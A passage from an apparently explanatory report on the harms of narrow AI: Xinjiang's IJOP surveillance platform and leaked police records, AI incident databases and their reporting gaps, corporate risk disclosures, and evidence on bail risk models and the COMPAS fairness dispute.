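Some of the behaviour it flagged was religious, such as preaching the Quran without permission or donating to a mosque, but most was not. The app's categories included using a phone registered to someone else, leaving one's home district without permission, staying abroad "too long" and avoiding the front door. It listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many of the virtual private networks (VPNs) people use to get around censorship. A person could also come under suspicion because of a relative, for example one who had just got a new phone number.

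### What officials had to do next

When the platform detected something unusual, it sent an official a task. If a household had used a lot of electricity, the task showed the dates and the meter reading. The official visited the household and chose an explanation from a menu that included renovation, new appliances and "no explanation", then decided whether the police should investigate further.

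At checkpoints, the platform recognised people by their identity cards, phones or faces. If it issued an alert, the alert named one of three actions: collect information, hold the person for interrogation or arrest them immediately. The app also scored officials on how well they completed their tasks.

People who stayed out of the camps could still lose much of their freedom. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim spent several weeks in a police detention centre. A week after his release, an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. Police told him to stay away from public places and said they updated the list every day. He had no formal way to find out what information the system held about him or to have it corrected.

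### Rules that a spreadsheet could follow

According to Human Rights Watch, much of the platform seemed to work by simple "if a, then b" conditions. To find the woman with her father's car, a computer only has to compare two columns of identity numbers and list the rows where they differ.

Secret police bulletins from June 2017 contain similar searches. They are among the China Cables, leaked documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published in 2019. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017), issued by the Communist Party body in charge of the crackdown, lists at least 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account three or more times with the same identity card. *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017) counts 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had become citizens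 of other countries and applied for Chinese visas. With the right records, software from the 1980s could have produced both results.

In 2016 the state-owned military contractor China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), whose subsidiary supplied the platform, announced a more ambitious system that would predict terrorism from unusual behaviour. Human Rights Watch never had access to the central computers, so it could not rule out that they ran more advanced analysis. Some parts of the IJOP, such as face matching, certainly used narrow AI, but much of what is visible in the app was ordinary database work. This makes the IJOP a strong example of how poorly a system's sophistication predicts the harm it can do.

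### One week in June 2017

*Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) reports that the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang between 19 and 25 June.

| What officials did | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent them to "education and training" (the camps) | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| Could not detain them for the time being | 5,508 | 22.6% |
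| Put them under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| Detained them as criminal suspects | 706 | 2.9% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 1.7% |

In one week, officials put 16,389 people in detention or camps, about two thirds of those flagged. The second row suggests they would have detained many of the others if they could have found them. The Irish Times' *China Cables* concluded that officials thought almost everyone the system flagged should be detained or interned.

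The bulletin lists six problems with the week's work, including that some people had moved away, others were using a dead person's papers, and public officials and university students were "difficult to handle". None of the six was that the platform had flagged harmless people. The bulletin discusses what to do when a check finds nothing wrong, but only for public officials, who had to clear matters up with their employer and write a guarantee. It also told local authorities to enter "unreliable" people into the platform for further monitoring, so one investigation could lead to another alert.

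At that pace, officials would have sent about 816,000 people to camps in a year from these four prefectures alone. Nobody outside the government knows whether the week was typical. The figures for individual prefectures in the English translation also don't add up to the totals, so some of them may be wrong. But the annual figure is in the same range as the estimates of up to a million detainees that Human Rights Watch called credible in 2019.

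### Why people on the Aksu list were in camps

The bulletin gives totals but few reasons for detention. The Aksu list, a leaked spreadsheet from late 2018, gives reasons for more than 2,000 detainees in one part of Aksu prefecture, usually in a sentence or two. Human Rights Watch (2020) concluded from the list that the vast majority were in camps for lawful, non-violent behaviour.

A woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T was listed as having "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. The list recorded their length to the second. When Human Rights Watch rang the number, Ms. T's sister answered. Another woman was in a camp because in 2013 she had made one trip to Kashgar and stayed one night in Hotan, both cities in Xinjiang. One man was listed for having studied the Quran in the mid-1980s. Others were listed for repeatedly switching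 off their phones, failing to pay rent on land or being born in 1980 or later.

Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for detaining about 200 people, a tenth of the list, but did not accuse any of them of committing, supporting or planning violence. About 40 had allegedly downloaded or shared extremist material. The other 160 or so were related to someone who had allegedly done so, or to someone detained on such grounds.

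### Quotas and tired officials

Parts of the campaign did not depend on the software. An official who worked with the IJOP told Human Rights Watch that local areas had quotas for arrests, and that he and his colleagues began to arrest people at random, including drunkards and people they thought lazy, and accuse them of extremism. Officials can fill camps this way without software. The government had also been sending 200,000 officials to visit people's homes regularly since 2014, two years before the platform existed.

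The platform extended the reach of surveillance. A village official might know who prays often, but could hardly list everyone who had received a foreign call three months earlier. The platform could search for such people across the whole region and pass their names to someone required to respond.

The same official said this broke down because officials had more tasks than they could finish and began to ask leading questions. If the system had lost track of a villager, they asked whether he had been working in the fields, and when he said yes, they recorded that everything was fine. Careless checking, which put innocent people in jail after police face matches in the United States, kept some innocent people out of camps in Xinjiang. A more automated platform would have removed that protection.

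Officials also used the data to vet applicants for police jobs and anti-poverty programmes. In one area, they used it to choose politically reliable people for a scheme that sent Uyghurs to work in factories elsewhere in China, often under coercive conditions.

### The case for counter-terrorism

China had reason to fear violence. Riots broke out in Xinjiang's capital in 2009, a bombing hit a market there in 2014, and attackers killed scores of people in other Chinese cities. Some Uyghurs joined armed groups in Afghanistan and Syria.

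*Xinjiang on the road to modern governance* (Xu, 2019), a defence of the policy in the state newspaper China Daily, says that an "integrated real-time platform" lets the authorities gather information on suspects quickly and that police can reach an incident within two or three minutes. It credits such technology with helping to keep the region free of terrorist cases for two years. *Full Text* (Xinhua, 2021), published by the state news agency, says that the measures do not target any ethnic group and that the law protects people's privacy.

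Attacks may well have become rarer, but a fall in violence would not show that the software caused it, because the government introduced the platform along with the camps, thousands of small police stations and new limits on travel. Outsiders also can't check the figures, because the state controls information about violence in the region.

Government figures suggest that the search went far beyond terrorists. The government says it arrested 12,995 terrorists in Xinjiang between 2014 and early 2019, using a broad legal definition of terrorism. The platform flagged nearly twice as many people in four prefectures in a single week.

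The claim of ethnic neutrality is partly right about the software, since most of the app's rules don't mention ethnicity or religion and the system collected data on everyone. But the claim doesn't fit the Aksu list. The list appears to come from an area where 80% of residents are Uyghurs, so a process that ignored ethnicity would have put about 400 people from other groups among 2,000 detainees. Human Rights Watch is confident that there were none. Officials might have kept separate lists for other groups, but no such list is publicly known.

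The UN human rights office rejected the government's account. Its assessment of Xinjiang (OHCHR, 2022) found that officials had arbitrarily detained Uyghurs and other Muslims on a large scale, at least from 2017 to 2019, and that this "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity". The office judged allegations of torture in the camps credible. It also found that the official signs of extremism were often personal choices. One local list of 75 signs included suddenly giving up drinking and smoking. The assessment described a pattern of surveillance in which the authorities could automatically flag people for downloading religious material or contacting someone abroad.

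A Chinese spokesperson called the assessment illegal and said it rested on a "presumption of guilt", according to China Daily. Officials had applied a similar standard to a man on the Aksu list, sending him to a camp because suspicion of him "cannot be eliminated". Macau Daily Times' *Human rights* reports that the government also published a 131-page reply describing extremist activity in Xinjiang in detail.

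### Checking the leaked documents

The Chinese embassy in London dismissed the China Cables as "pure fabrication and fake news" in a statement printed in The Guardian's *China's response to the leaked Xinjiang camp cables* (2019). James Mulvenon, an expert on classified Chinese documents, told ICIJ that the cables matched every official template he had seen. A skilled forger could copy a template, so agreement between separate sources is stronger evidence. The app, the bulletins and the Aksu list reached the outside world by different routes and describe the same system. Xu's article also confirms that Xinjiang had a platform of this kind, though it does not mention camps.

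Human Rights Watch tested the Aksu list in several ways. Uyghurs living abroad recognised 18 names as close relatives. Of 27 Chinese phone numbers on the list, 14 led to accounts on the messaging app WeChat, most of which appeared to belong to Uyghurs from Aksu. Two of nearly 200 identity numbers matched an official court blacklist. None of the 20 people listed with a past crime appeared in the national database of verdicts, but that database is far from complete, so the missing names are only weak evidence against the list.

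OHCHR judged a number of the leaked Xinjiang documents highly likely to be authentic but could not verify others. It based no finding on the leaked documents alone. It also interviewed 40 people with direct knowledge of the region, 26 of whom had been detained or had worked in detention facilities there.

Independent investigators have not been able to examine the central system or the full detention records. The UN's human rights chief asked for unrestricted access to China in 2018 and had no progress to report three years later, according to ISHR's *breaking down the UN's Xinjiang report*.

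### Harm that grows with accuracy

Ms. T had received four calls from abroad, and officials sent her to a camp because the platform correctly flagged her foreign contacts. She was a false positive if the platform was meant to identify terrorists, but not if it was meant to identify people with foreign contacts.

Suppose a county of 100,000 people decides to detain everyone who has spoken to someone abroad, which is 10,000 people. Officials first rely on tips from neighbours and detain 2,500 people, 500 of them by mistake. They then get complete phone records and identify all 10,000 without error, so they release the 500 and detain another 8,000. The number of people in camps has risen from 2,500 to 10,000, even though every standard measure of accuracy has improved.

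Equal treatment would not solve this either. If the county detained Han Chinese residents, who belong to China's majority group, at the same rate for calling their sisters, it would remove any ethnic gap only by adding victims.

The IJOP is a case of harm by design, even though its official purpose was public safety and many of its components have harmless uses. The authorities had no technical obstacle to a more accurate search for people planning attacks, which would have spared nearly everyone on the Aksu list. They chose to treat prayer, travel and family ties as threats, so a data scientist who corrected the platform's mistakes would have helped them carry out that choice. A better target helped with the hospital risk score because the hospital wanted to find the sickest patients.

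Compensation is also unlikely to change the authorities' behaviour. Officials in Xinjiang counted detentions as results, and no independent court could make them pay.

### What suppliers owe

Outside pressure has therefore fallen partly on the companies that supplied the technology. An Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025) found that American companies "to a large degree designed and built China's surveillance state", with sales worth billions of dollars. The companies kept selling despite repeated warnings from Congress and the press about how the police were using such tools.

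Much of the evidence came from the leaked emails and database of Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance company. According to an AP report on the leak carried by the Tribune, Landasoft's software was central to the detention campaign and graded almost the entire Uyghur population. AP also reported that the emails show IBM's agents in China sold its i2 software, which investigators use to map connections between people, to the Xinjiang police during the 2010s. IBM called any such dealings "old, stale interactions" and said that it knew of no current abuse and had no control over any misuse.

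That defence has some force for a program that detectives in many countries use on ordinary crimes. A company can't foresee everything a customer will do, and it may be unable to disable software years after a sale, but it can find out who the customer is. By the time of the later sales, the Chinese government's treatment of Uyghurs was widely known, and a tool for mapping someone's contacts is especially dangerous when police treat contacts as offences. CETC has a much weaker excuse, since its subsidiaries built the IJOP and its app for this particular customer.

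Investigators can also easily accuse the wrong company. Human Rights Watch first reported that the app used face recognition from Face++, made by the Chinese company Megvii. Megvii objected, and Human Rights Watch corrected its report after confirming that the Face++ code in the app did not work. A supplier's name in a program is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the supplier took part.

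OHCHR recommends that surveillance companies assess in advance whether their products could contribute to abuses. A seller could do this without secret documents by asking what data the buyer will connect to the software, what happens to people the software flags, and whether they can appeal.

### Sanctions and the system in 2026

The United States restricted exports to Xinjiang's police and several Chinese surveillance companies in October 2019. In July 2020 it imposed sanctions on Zhu Hailun, the security chief whose handwritten note ordered local leaders to act on the June bulletin. The European Union, Britain and Canada followed with their own sanctions in March 2021. Chinese officials said these governments were using human rights "as an excuse", according to *The 6th Press conference by Xinjiang Uygur Autonomous Region on Xinjiang-related Issues* (Chinese Consulate General in Toronto,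 2021).

Surveillance purchases continued despite sanctions and export controls. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS, traced the supply of surveillance technology to Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. It found similar systems in all four regions, and procurement networks designed to get around the restrictions. The study draws on more than 300,000 government and company procurement records, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). Such records show what the state decided to buy, but not how well the equipment works or how officials use it. The restrictions may still have made some purchases slower or more expensive.

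It is unclear whether the IJOP still operates. The government says it has closed the camps, but OHCHR noted in 2022 that the laws behind them remained and that the authorities seemed to be relying more on long prison sentences. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) describes a decade of severe repression and calls for a stronger international response.

Similar systems have appeared elsewhere in China. A January 2020 procurement document shows that CETC built an IJOP for about $43 million in the capital of Ningxia, the region with the highest concentration of Hui, another Muslim group. There is less evidence that such systems have been exported. Franco (2026) argues in *Beijing's Uyghur Surveillance Model Is Being Exported to Afghanistan* that the model is spreading abroad, but one commentary can't establish that such a system is running in Afghanistan.

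Export controls work best on technology that few countries can make, such as advanced chips for analysing video from thousands of cameras. They can do little to stop software that compares petrol purchases with car registrations, because any government with both databases can run it on an ordinary computer.

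## What incident records show about who is harmed

The hospital risk score, the Dutch benefits model and the IJOP are well known because researchers, courts or leaked documents exposed how they worked. But such cases can't show how often narrow AI does serious harm, or to whom. Researchers study those questions using databases of hundreds or thousands of incidents.

### From a news story to a data point

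The best-known collection of incident records is the AI Incident Database. A nonprofit launched it in November 2020 so that people who build AI could learn from past failures, as the transport industry does from crash records. Anyone can submit a source, usually a news article, and editors then decide whether it describes a new event or one already in the database.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. A near harm could be a bank employee stopping a customer from sending money to a scammer using a cloned voice. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on usually doesn't count. Editors record what the sources allege and don't rule on whether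 every allegation is true.

Each entry lists the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties. The guide treats anyone who intentionally uses a system as a deployer, so the term covers both a police department and a schoolboy who makes a fake nude of a classmate.

Researchers then code the entries by answering the same questions about each one. When CSET's coders fill in the AI Incident Database's form, for example, they must decide whether any tangible loss, damage or injury occurred. Some teams now leave most of the reading to language models and check a sample by hand.

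Counting entries in incident records is a poor way to measure harm, because one entry may describe a single wrongful arrest or a policy that ruined thousands of families. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 12 entries from 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The software used in the study estimated that these entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm.

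Totals also depend on how a database finds incidents. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor. The monitor retrieves news about AI and uses language models to classify it, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The monitor processes articles in four-day windows, so a lawsuit reported months after an accident can be counted as a second incident.

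### Six ways that AI hurts people

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a CSET report, describes six mechanisms by which AI leads to harm. Hoffmann derived them from more than 200 incidents that CSET had already studied, then tested them on a random sample of 200 incidents from the database.

| Mechanism | How the harm arises | Example from the report |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system for a harmful purpose | Apps that make fake nudes |
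| Misuse | A user does harm against the developer's intentions | Trolls who report minority creators' videos en masse so that TikTok's software removes them |
| Attack | Someone exploits a weakness in the system's security | Prompts that trick a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards |
| AI failure | The system makes errors, breaks down or produces biased output | Software in Arkansas that miscalculated home care for more than 19% of the disabled people in a program |
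| Failure of human oversight | The person who should catch a mistake doesn't | Visa cancellations based on a faulty voice check |
| Integration harm | A working system hurts people because of the setting | Shift scheduling at Starbucks |

The visa case shows how badly human review can fail. ETS, a testing company, used voice recognition to find people who had taken an English test for UK visa applicants. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings, so a flag gave almost no information about who had cheated. Two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared a test invalid, and they agreed to invalidate more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then cancelled thousands of visas and began deportations.

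AI failures were the most common mechanism in the random sample, contributing to 89 of the 200 incidents. An incident can involve several mechanisms. For example, a wrongful arrest after a false face match usually involves both an AI failure and a failure of oversight.

In another 48 incidents, almost a quarter of the sample, Hoffmann couldn't tell harm by design from misuse, because outsiders rarely know which model someone used or what its developer intended. The distinction matters because the two call for different remedies, as with a nudify app and a photo editor that someone misuses.

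A later classification gives a different ranking. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) describes data from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that attribute 567 of 1,498 incidents to malicious actors and 314 to system failures and limitations. The rankings differ partly because Hoffmann counts biased output as an AI failure, whereas MIT has a separate category for discrimination and toxic content, with 243 incidents.

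### When the software works

Integration harm is the least intuitive of the six, because it happens even when the software works as intended and nobody means any harm. Starbucks used software that predicted how busy each store would be and assigned shifts to match. Workers often learned their schedules at short notice, and their weekly hours varied widely.

A barista who earns $15 an hour may work 32 hours one week and 18 the next, even if the forecast used to set her hours is right both weeks. Her pay then drops from $480 to $270. She also can't easily take a second job or book childcare, because she doesn't know when she will be working.

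Hoffmann thinks Starbucks probably didn't intend this and failed to consider what its staff needed. The company saved on wages when stores were quiet, while its workers had to deal with uncertain hours. In the adoption formula, *s* (the share of other people's losses that the deployer ends up bearing) was low unless enough workers quit. Starbucks could have kept the forecasts and still guaranteed everyone a minimum number of hours and two weeks' notice of their shifts, though it would have saved less. Hoffmann recommends that deployers consult the people affected before adopting such a system, which would probably have revealed the problem.

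### Whether harm follows capability

Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm so far "correlates only weakly with model capabilities". She objects to policies that use a model's computing power to predict its danger, because they overlook simple systems that people deploy carelessly.

Her evidence for the correlation is a set of examples, many involving single-purpose systems. She did not score each system's capability or calculate a correlation. The examples support her objection to rules that cover only the most powerful models, but they don't show how harm varies with capability across all systems.

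The database also can't show which kind of system is more likely to cause an incident each time it is used, because it doesn't count how often people use each kind. If simple systems caused 900 incidents in 9 billion uses and highly capable ones caused 300 in 1 billion, the simple systems would have three times as many incidents, but the capable ones would be three times as likely to cause one on any given use.

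Mengesha and colleagues use a chatbot example to show why incident counts should be compared with usage. Matching entries in the database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Over the same period, the researchers estimate that conversations in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm tripled from 4 million to 12 million, while those in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share that went badly therefore fell from 60% to about a third. These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for its own users to every company's chatbots.

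Precautions can also hide a link between capability and harm. Ladders injure far more people than airliners do, partly because regulators watch airliners so closely. Similarly, developers sometimes restrict access to their most capable models, so few incidents may mean the restrictions work. In that case, a weak correlation between capability and harm wouldn't justify removing the restrictions.

Hoffmann's conclusion also applies only to the past. Her sample ends in 2025, and the systems available now are much more capable.

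### Users and bystanders

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) asked whether AI harms its users or other people. They took 499 incidents involving generative AI from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar collection. Two researchers coded the incidents by hand.

Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system. In 198 of them, about 40%, someone used the system maliciously, often to make a deepfake for a scam, a political smear or pornography. Another 80 involved undisclosed or unwelcome use, such as writers flooding magazines with AI-generated stories. The most common cause of harm to users was a system that stated falsehoods as fact.

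Some of these harms may never have happened, because the researchers coded the worst case when a report didn't make clear whether anyone had suffered. For example, one chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and the researchers assumed this was the wrong decision.

An earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In 2024 they used language models to classify 639 reports of incidents involving all kinds of AI. According to Li and colleagues, Velázquez's team found that the vast majority of incidents harmed the person directly interacting with the system, and that most of the harm was not malicious.

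Li and colleagues think the results differ because generative AI harms people differently. A scammer can use a voice generator on strangers, whereas a failing driver-assistance system often injures its own driver. They cite a separate study of speech generators, which also found that most of the harm fell on people who hadn't used them. That study supports their view of generative AI but doesn't test the finding about older systems.

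Definitions may account for some of the gap. Li and colleagues count people as interacting with a system only if they do so directly and intentionally. Suppose that of 100 incidents, 50 involve an agency's software wrongly scoring someone's claim, 30 involve a device injuring its user and 20 involve a device injuring a passer-by. If having your claim scored counts as interacting with the software, 80 of the 100 victims were interacting with the system that harmed them. If it doesn't, only 30 were. Coding both sets of incidents by one definition would show how much of the gap comes from definitions.

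Neither study directly tests whether the people harmed are the people a system was supposed to benefit. Users and intended beneficiaries are often different people. The patients missed by the hospital risk score never used it, but the care program was meant for patients like them. Li and colleagues also suggest that people who don't use generative AI suffer most of the harm while missing out on the benefits. A woman depicted in a fake nude, for example, is harmed and gains nothing. But incident databases don't record benefits, so they can't show that non-users miss out in general. For example, they wouldn't include a patient who benefits because a doctor used AI to catch a dangerous drug interaction.

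### Age, sex, class and race

Early attempts to measure who is harmed most looked at one trait at a time. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* reports that in CSET's first coding of the database, among cases where harm fell unevenly across groups, it differed by race in 30% and by sex in 19%.

In *Why AI Harms Can't Be Fixed One Identity at a Time*, Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) used a language model to identify 1,513 harmed subjects and their social identities from 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents. Age and political identity appeared about as often as race and gender, although risk assessments that consider combinations of traits look almost entirely at race and gender. Harm was up to three times as high for adolescent girls, lower-class people of colour and upper-class political elites.

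People with two particular traits can be unusually common among victims even when people with either trait alone are not. Suppose that 20% of 1,500 victims are teenagers and 30% are female. If age and sex were unrelated, about 90 victims (6%) would be teenage girls. If there are actually 270, that is three times as many as the separate figures imply. A company that checked its product's effects on teenagers and on women separately could easily miss this. Fake nudes made by classmates are one likely reason for a high figure among teenage girls.

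These are counts of news coverage, so they are likely to overrepresent prominent victims such as political elites. A deepfake of a shopkeeper is less likely to be reported than a deepfake of a president. Bogucka and colleagues report that their method was 98% accurate, but that figure measures how well the software read the reports. It doesn't account for victims whom no journalist wrote about, or whose class or race the article left out.

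### What companies tell their investors

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must disclose in their filings the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Harm to other people belongs in these filings only if it could cost the company money. The filings therefore roughly show which harms companies expect to pay for, which is what *s* measures.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) sorted AI incidents and the risks in company filings into the same 24 types. In half of the 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after the event, the company disclosed no risk of the relevant type either before the incident or in its next filing.

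The gap was largest for harms to society. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms such as disinformation, mass surveillance and the concentration of power. In November 2024 Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, disclosed that type of risk in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, a type of risk that Alphabet did not disclose in its filings.

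The adoption formula roughly predicts this. A car crash victim can sue, and Tesla had already disclosed the relevant risk in 93% of its incidents. But when millions of people get news of slightly lower quality, hardly anyone has a claim worth taking to court.

The financial effect of an incident also depends on the company's size. A $20 million settlement is a fifth of annual revenue for a company that takes in $100 million, but only 0.005% for one that takes in $400 billion. At a company that large, an injury that changes a warehouse worker's life may not affect the share price. This may be why Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents.

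Even incidents that count as disclosed often had only a vague warning, since almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI. For safety failures, most of the matching passages mentioned possible harm only to the company itself.

The researchers saw the filings but not the costs, so they can't tell whether an undisclosed harm cost a company nothing or the company left it out. Leaving out a harm that doesn't matter to investors may also be legal. The share of incidents that went undisclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but harms to society are still almost entirely missing from the filings.

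Allmendinger and colleagues want companies to disclose harm to others even when the harm costs the company nothing. Publicity can help, since injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. The researchers also suggest that regulators could fine companies for such harms, which would raise *s* directly. But filings and investors have little influence over a police force or a benefits agency. Of the 9,001 incidents the researchers collected, 6,771 involved no company that files with the US regulator.

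### The harms that nobody records

Mengesha and colleagues describe six conditions that must be met before a harm enters a database. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it. The report must then reach the database, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident.

Differences at each hurdle compound. If a dramatic event has a 90% chance of clearing each one, it has a 53% chance of clearing all six. A quiet harm with a 50% chance at each has less than a 2% chance of clearing them all. The database would then hold about 34 times as many dramatic events as quiet ones if both were equally common.

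Incident records will almost certainly include a death caused by a driverless car in California. Mengesha and colleagues contrast a death like this with the harm done by a credit score that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. That harm may go unrecorded because each applicant sees only a refusal, and the lender may replace the software before anyone notices the pattern.

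Chicago's experience with ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire and alerts the police, shows how hard it can be to recognise that AI contributed to a harm. Hoffmann describes a 2024 evaluation which found that the system led to about 70 police dispatches a day, twice as many as before. As a result, officers took longer to reach people who had called the emergency number and were less likely to make an arrest. Someone who waited longer for help after a burglary had no reason to connect the delay with a gunshot detector, so finding the harm took a statistical study of six years of data.

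Organisations that know about a harm seldom disclose it voluntarily. The companies in Allmendinger and colleagues' study reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethics incidents, also found that developers and users report too little. Most entries therefore depend on journalists, who have good reasons to prefer a new and shocking story to one about a common harm, such as a wrongly refused claim.

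News coverage affects each of the counts differently. Li and colleagues warn that deepfakes may be overreported because they are sensational and easy to understand. Harms that build up in users over years, such as dependence on a chatbot or the loss of a skill, rarely make the news as single events, so better records of them would raise the share of recorded harm that falls on users. Hoffmann suspects that her sample understates how common integration harm is. In the MIT data, socioeconomic and environmental harms account for 24 of the 1,498 incidents, which probably reflects news coverage more than how often these harms occur.

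Comparing one year with the next avoids part of the problem, but only while journalists' interest in AI stays constant. If they report one in fifty wrongful benefit cuts every year, a doubling in reports indicates a doubling in cuts. But interest in AI has risen sharply since ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

Compulsory reporting would help, but the present rules do little for victims of narrow AI. Under the EU's AI Act, reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems go to the authorities, not the public. California's law, and New York's from January 2027, apply only to a few developers of the most advanced models and only to extreme events, so a faulty fraud score at a welfare office would not qualify.

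For common harms, surveys and random checks, like the inspector general's review of Medicare Advantage denials, work better than waiting for reports.

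## Whether better predictions, fairness tests or narrower tools remove the harm

Someone could accept that narrow AI has hurt many people and still object that the alternatives are worse or that the faults can be fixed. People made bad decisions long before they had software, statisticians can test a model for bias, and a tool that does one job may be safer than a general-purpose chatbot. People also disagree about whether worrying about superintelligence draws attention away from harms like these.

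### Software against bail judges

Some of the best evidence that software can outperform people comes from American courts. After an arrest, a judge decides, often within minutes, whether to release the defendant or jail them until trial. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published a model that used New York City court records to predict which defendants would fail to appear for trial. They also simulated what would have happened if the model had chosen whom to jail.

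Computer scientist Narayanan's *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) quotes their main result, that the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime, while reducing racial disparities. "Crime" is confusing here because the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest*, which describes an earlier version of the study, gives 24.7% as the fall in failures to appear in court. It reports that other types of crime fell by 11.1%.

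If judges jail 300 people and 150 of those they release miss their court dates, using the model could reduce the number of missed court dates to about 113 without jailing more people. Alternatively, it could reduce the number of people jailed to 174 without increasing missed court dates.

Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it from released defendants with similar records and checked the estimate by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Judges lack the same evidence. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* points out that they find out about a mistaken release when the defendant misses court but never find out about a mistaken detention, which may make them too harsh.

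The simulation shows that a court could make better choices about whom to jail. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson (2022) tried to answer the separate question of how many people it should jail. They surveyed people on whether they would rather be the victim of a certain crime or spend a certain time in jail. Respondents considered even short stays in jail so bad that detention could be justified only for someone who posed an extremely high risk of serious crime. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing risk tool can identify such people.

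Detention has to prevent a lot of crime to justify the harm it does. Suppose people dislike a month in jail as much as being robbed, and a court jails 100 defendants for a month each, five of whom would otherwise have committed a robbery. Detention has then prevented five robberies by doing as much harm as 100. A better model might raise the five to ten, but detention would still do ten times as much harm as it prevented. A missed court date usually does much less damage than a robbery, so jailing people to prevent one is even harder to justify.

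Survey answers about hypothetical choices are weak evidence for exact figures, and crime also frightens people other than its victims. But detaining low-risk defendants would be justified only if the survey were wrong by a very large factor. The survey also suggests that Kleinberg's option of jailing fewer people does more good than the option of keeping the number jailed the same.

### What judges did with the scores

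The bail simulation assumes that the model decides. In practice judges see a score and do what they like with it.

When Kentucky introduced risk scores, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Megan Stevenson, whose research Narayanan cites, found that this happened because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient, while judges in racially mixed urban areas changed less. Within any one county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups.

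For example, suppose rural judges raise their release rate by 10 percentage points and urban judges by 2. If 80% of white defendants and 20% of Black defendants appear before rural judges, the release rate rises by 8.4 points for white defendants and 3.6 for Black defendants. An audit of the score or of any single courtroom would find nothing wrong.

Judges also overrule the scores, sometimes for a good reason that the model doesn't account for, such as a belief that young defendants are less to blame for what they do. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that only about 10% of judges predicted misconduct more accurately than the algorithm when they overruled it, apparently because they used information it lacked. Most judges would have predicted misconduct better by following the score, though predicting misconduct is only part of a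 judge's job.

This evidence is a strong argument against assuming that human judgment is safer, but it does not apply to every tool. Courts have large numbers of past cases and soon learn whether a released defendant appeared in court. Amsterdam's Smart Check was no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. A buyer has to compare each tool with the people it would replace or advise, and then check what the people it advises do with it.

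### Two fairness tests that conflict

A second objection is that developers can find and remove a model's bias. The best-known attempt to test for bias produced opposite conclusions about the same software.

COMPAS is a tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?* (Kong, 2025) describes ProPublica as wanting equal false positive rates and Northpointe as wanting predictive parity, meaning that the same share of high-risk labels is correct in each group.

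Both claims can be true, and simple arithmetic shows why. Call the share of a group who reoffend *p*, the base rate. Let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of flags that are right, and FNR (false negative rate) the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. In a group of *N* people:

1. *pN* people reoffend, and the tool correctly flags *pN* × (1 − FNR) of them.
2. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is *pN* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
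3. (1 − *p*)*N* people do not reoffend. Dividing the wrong flags by this number gives the false positive rate (FPR):

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The table uses invented groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 350 | 210 |
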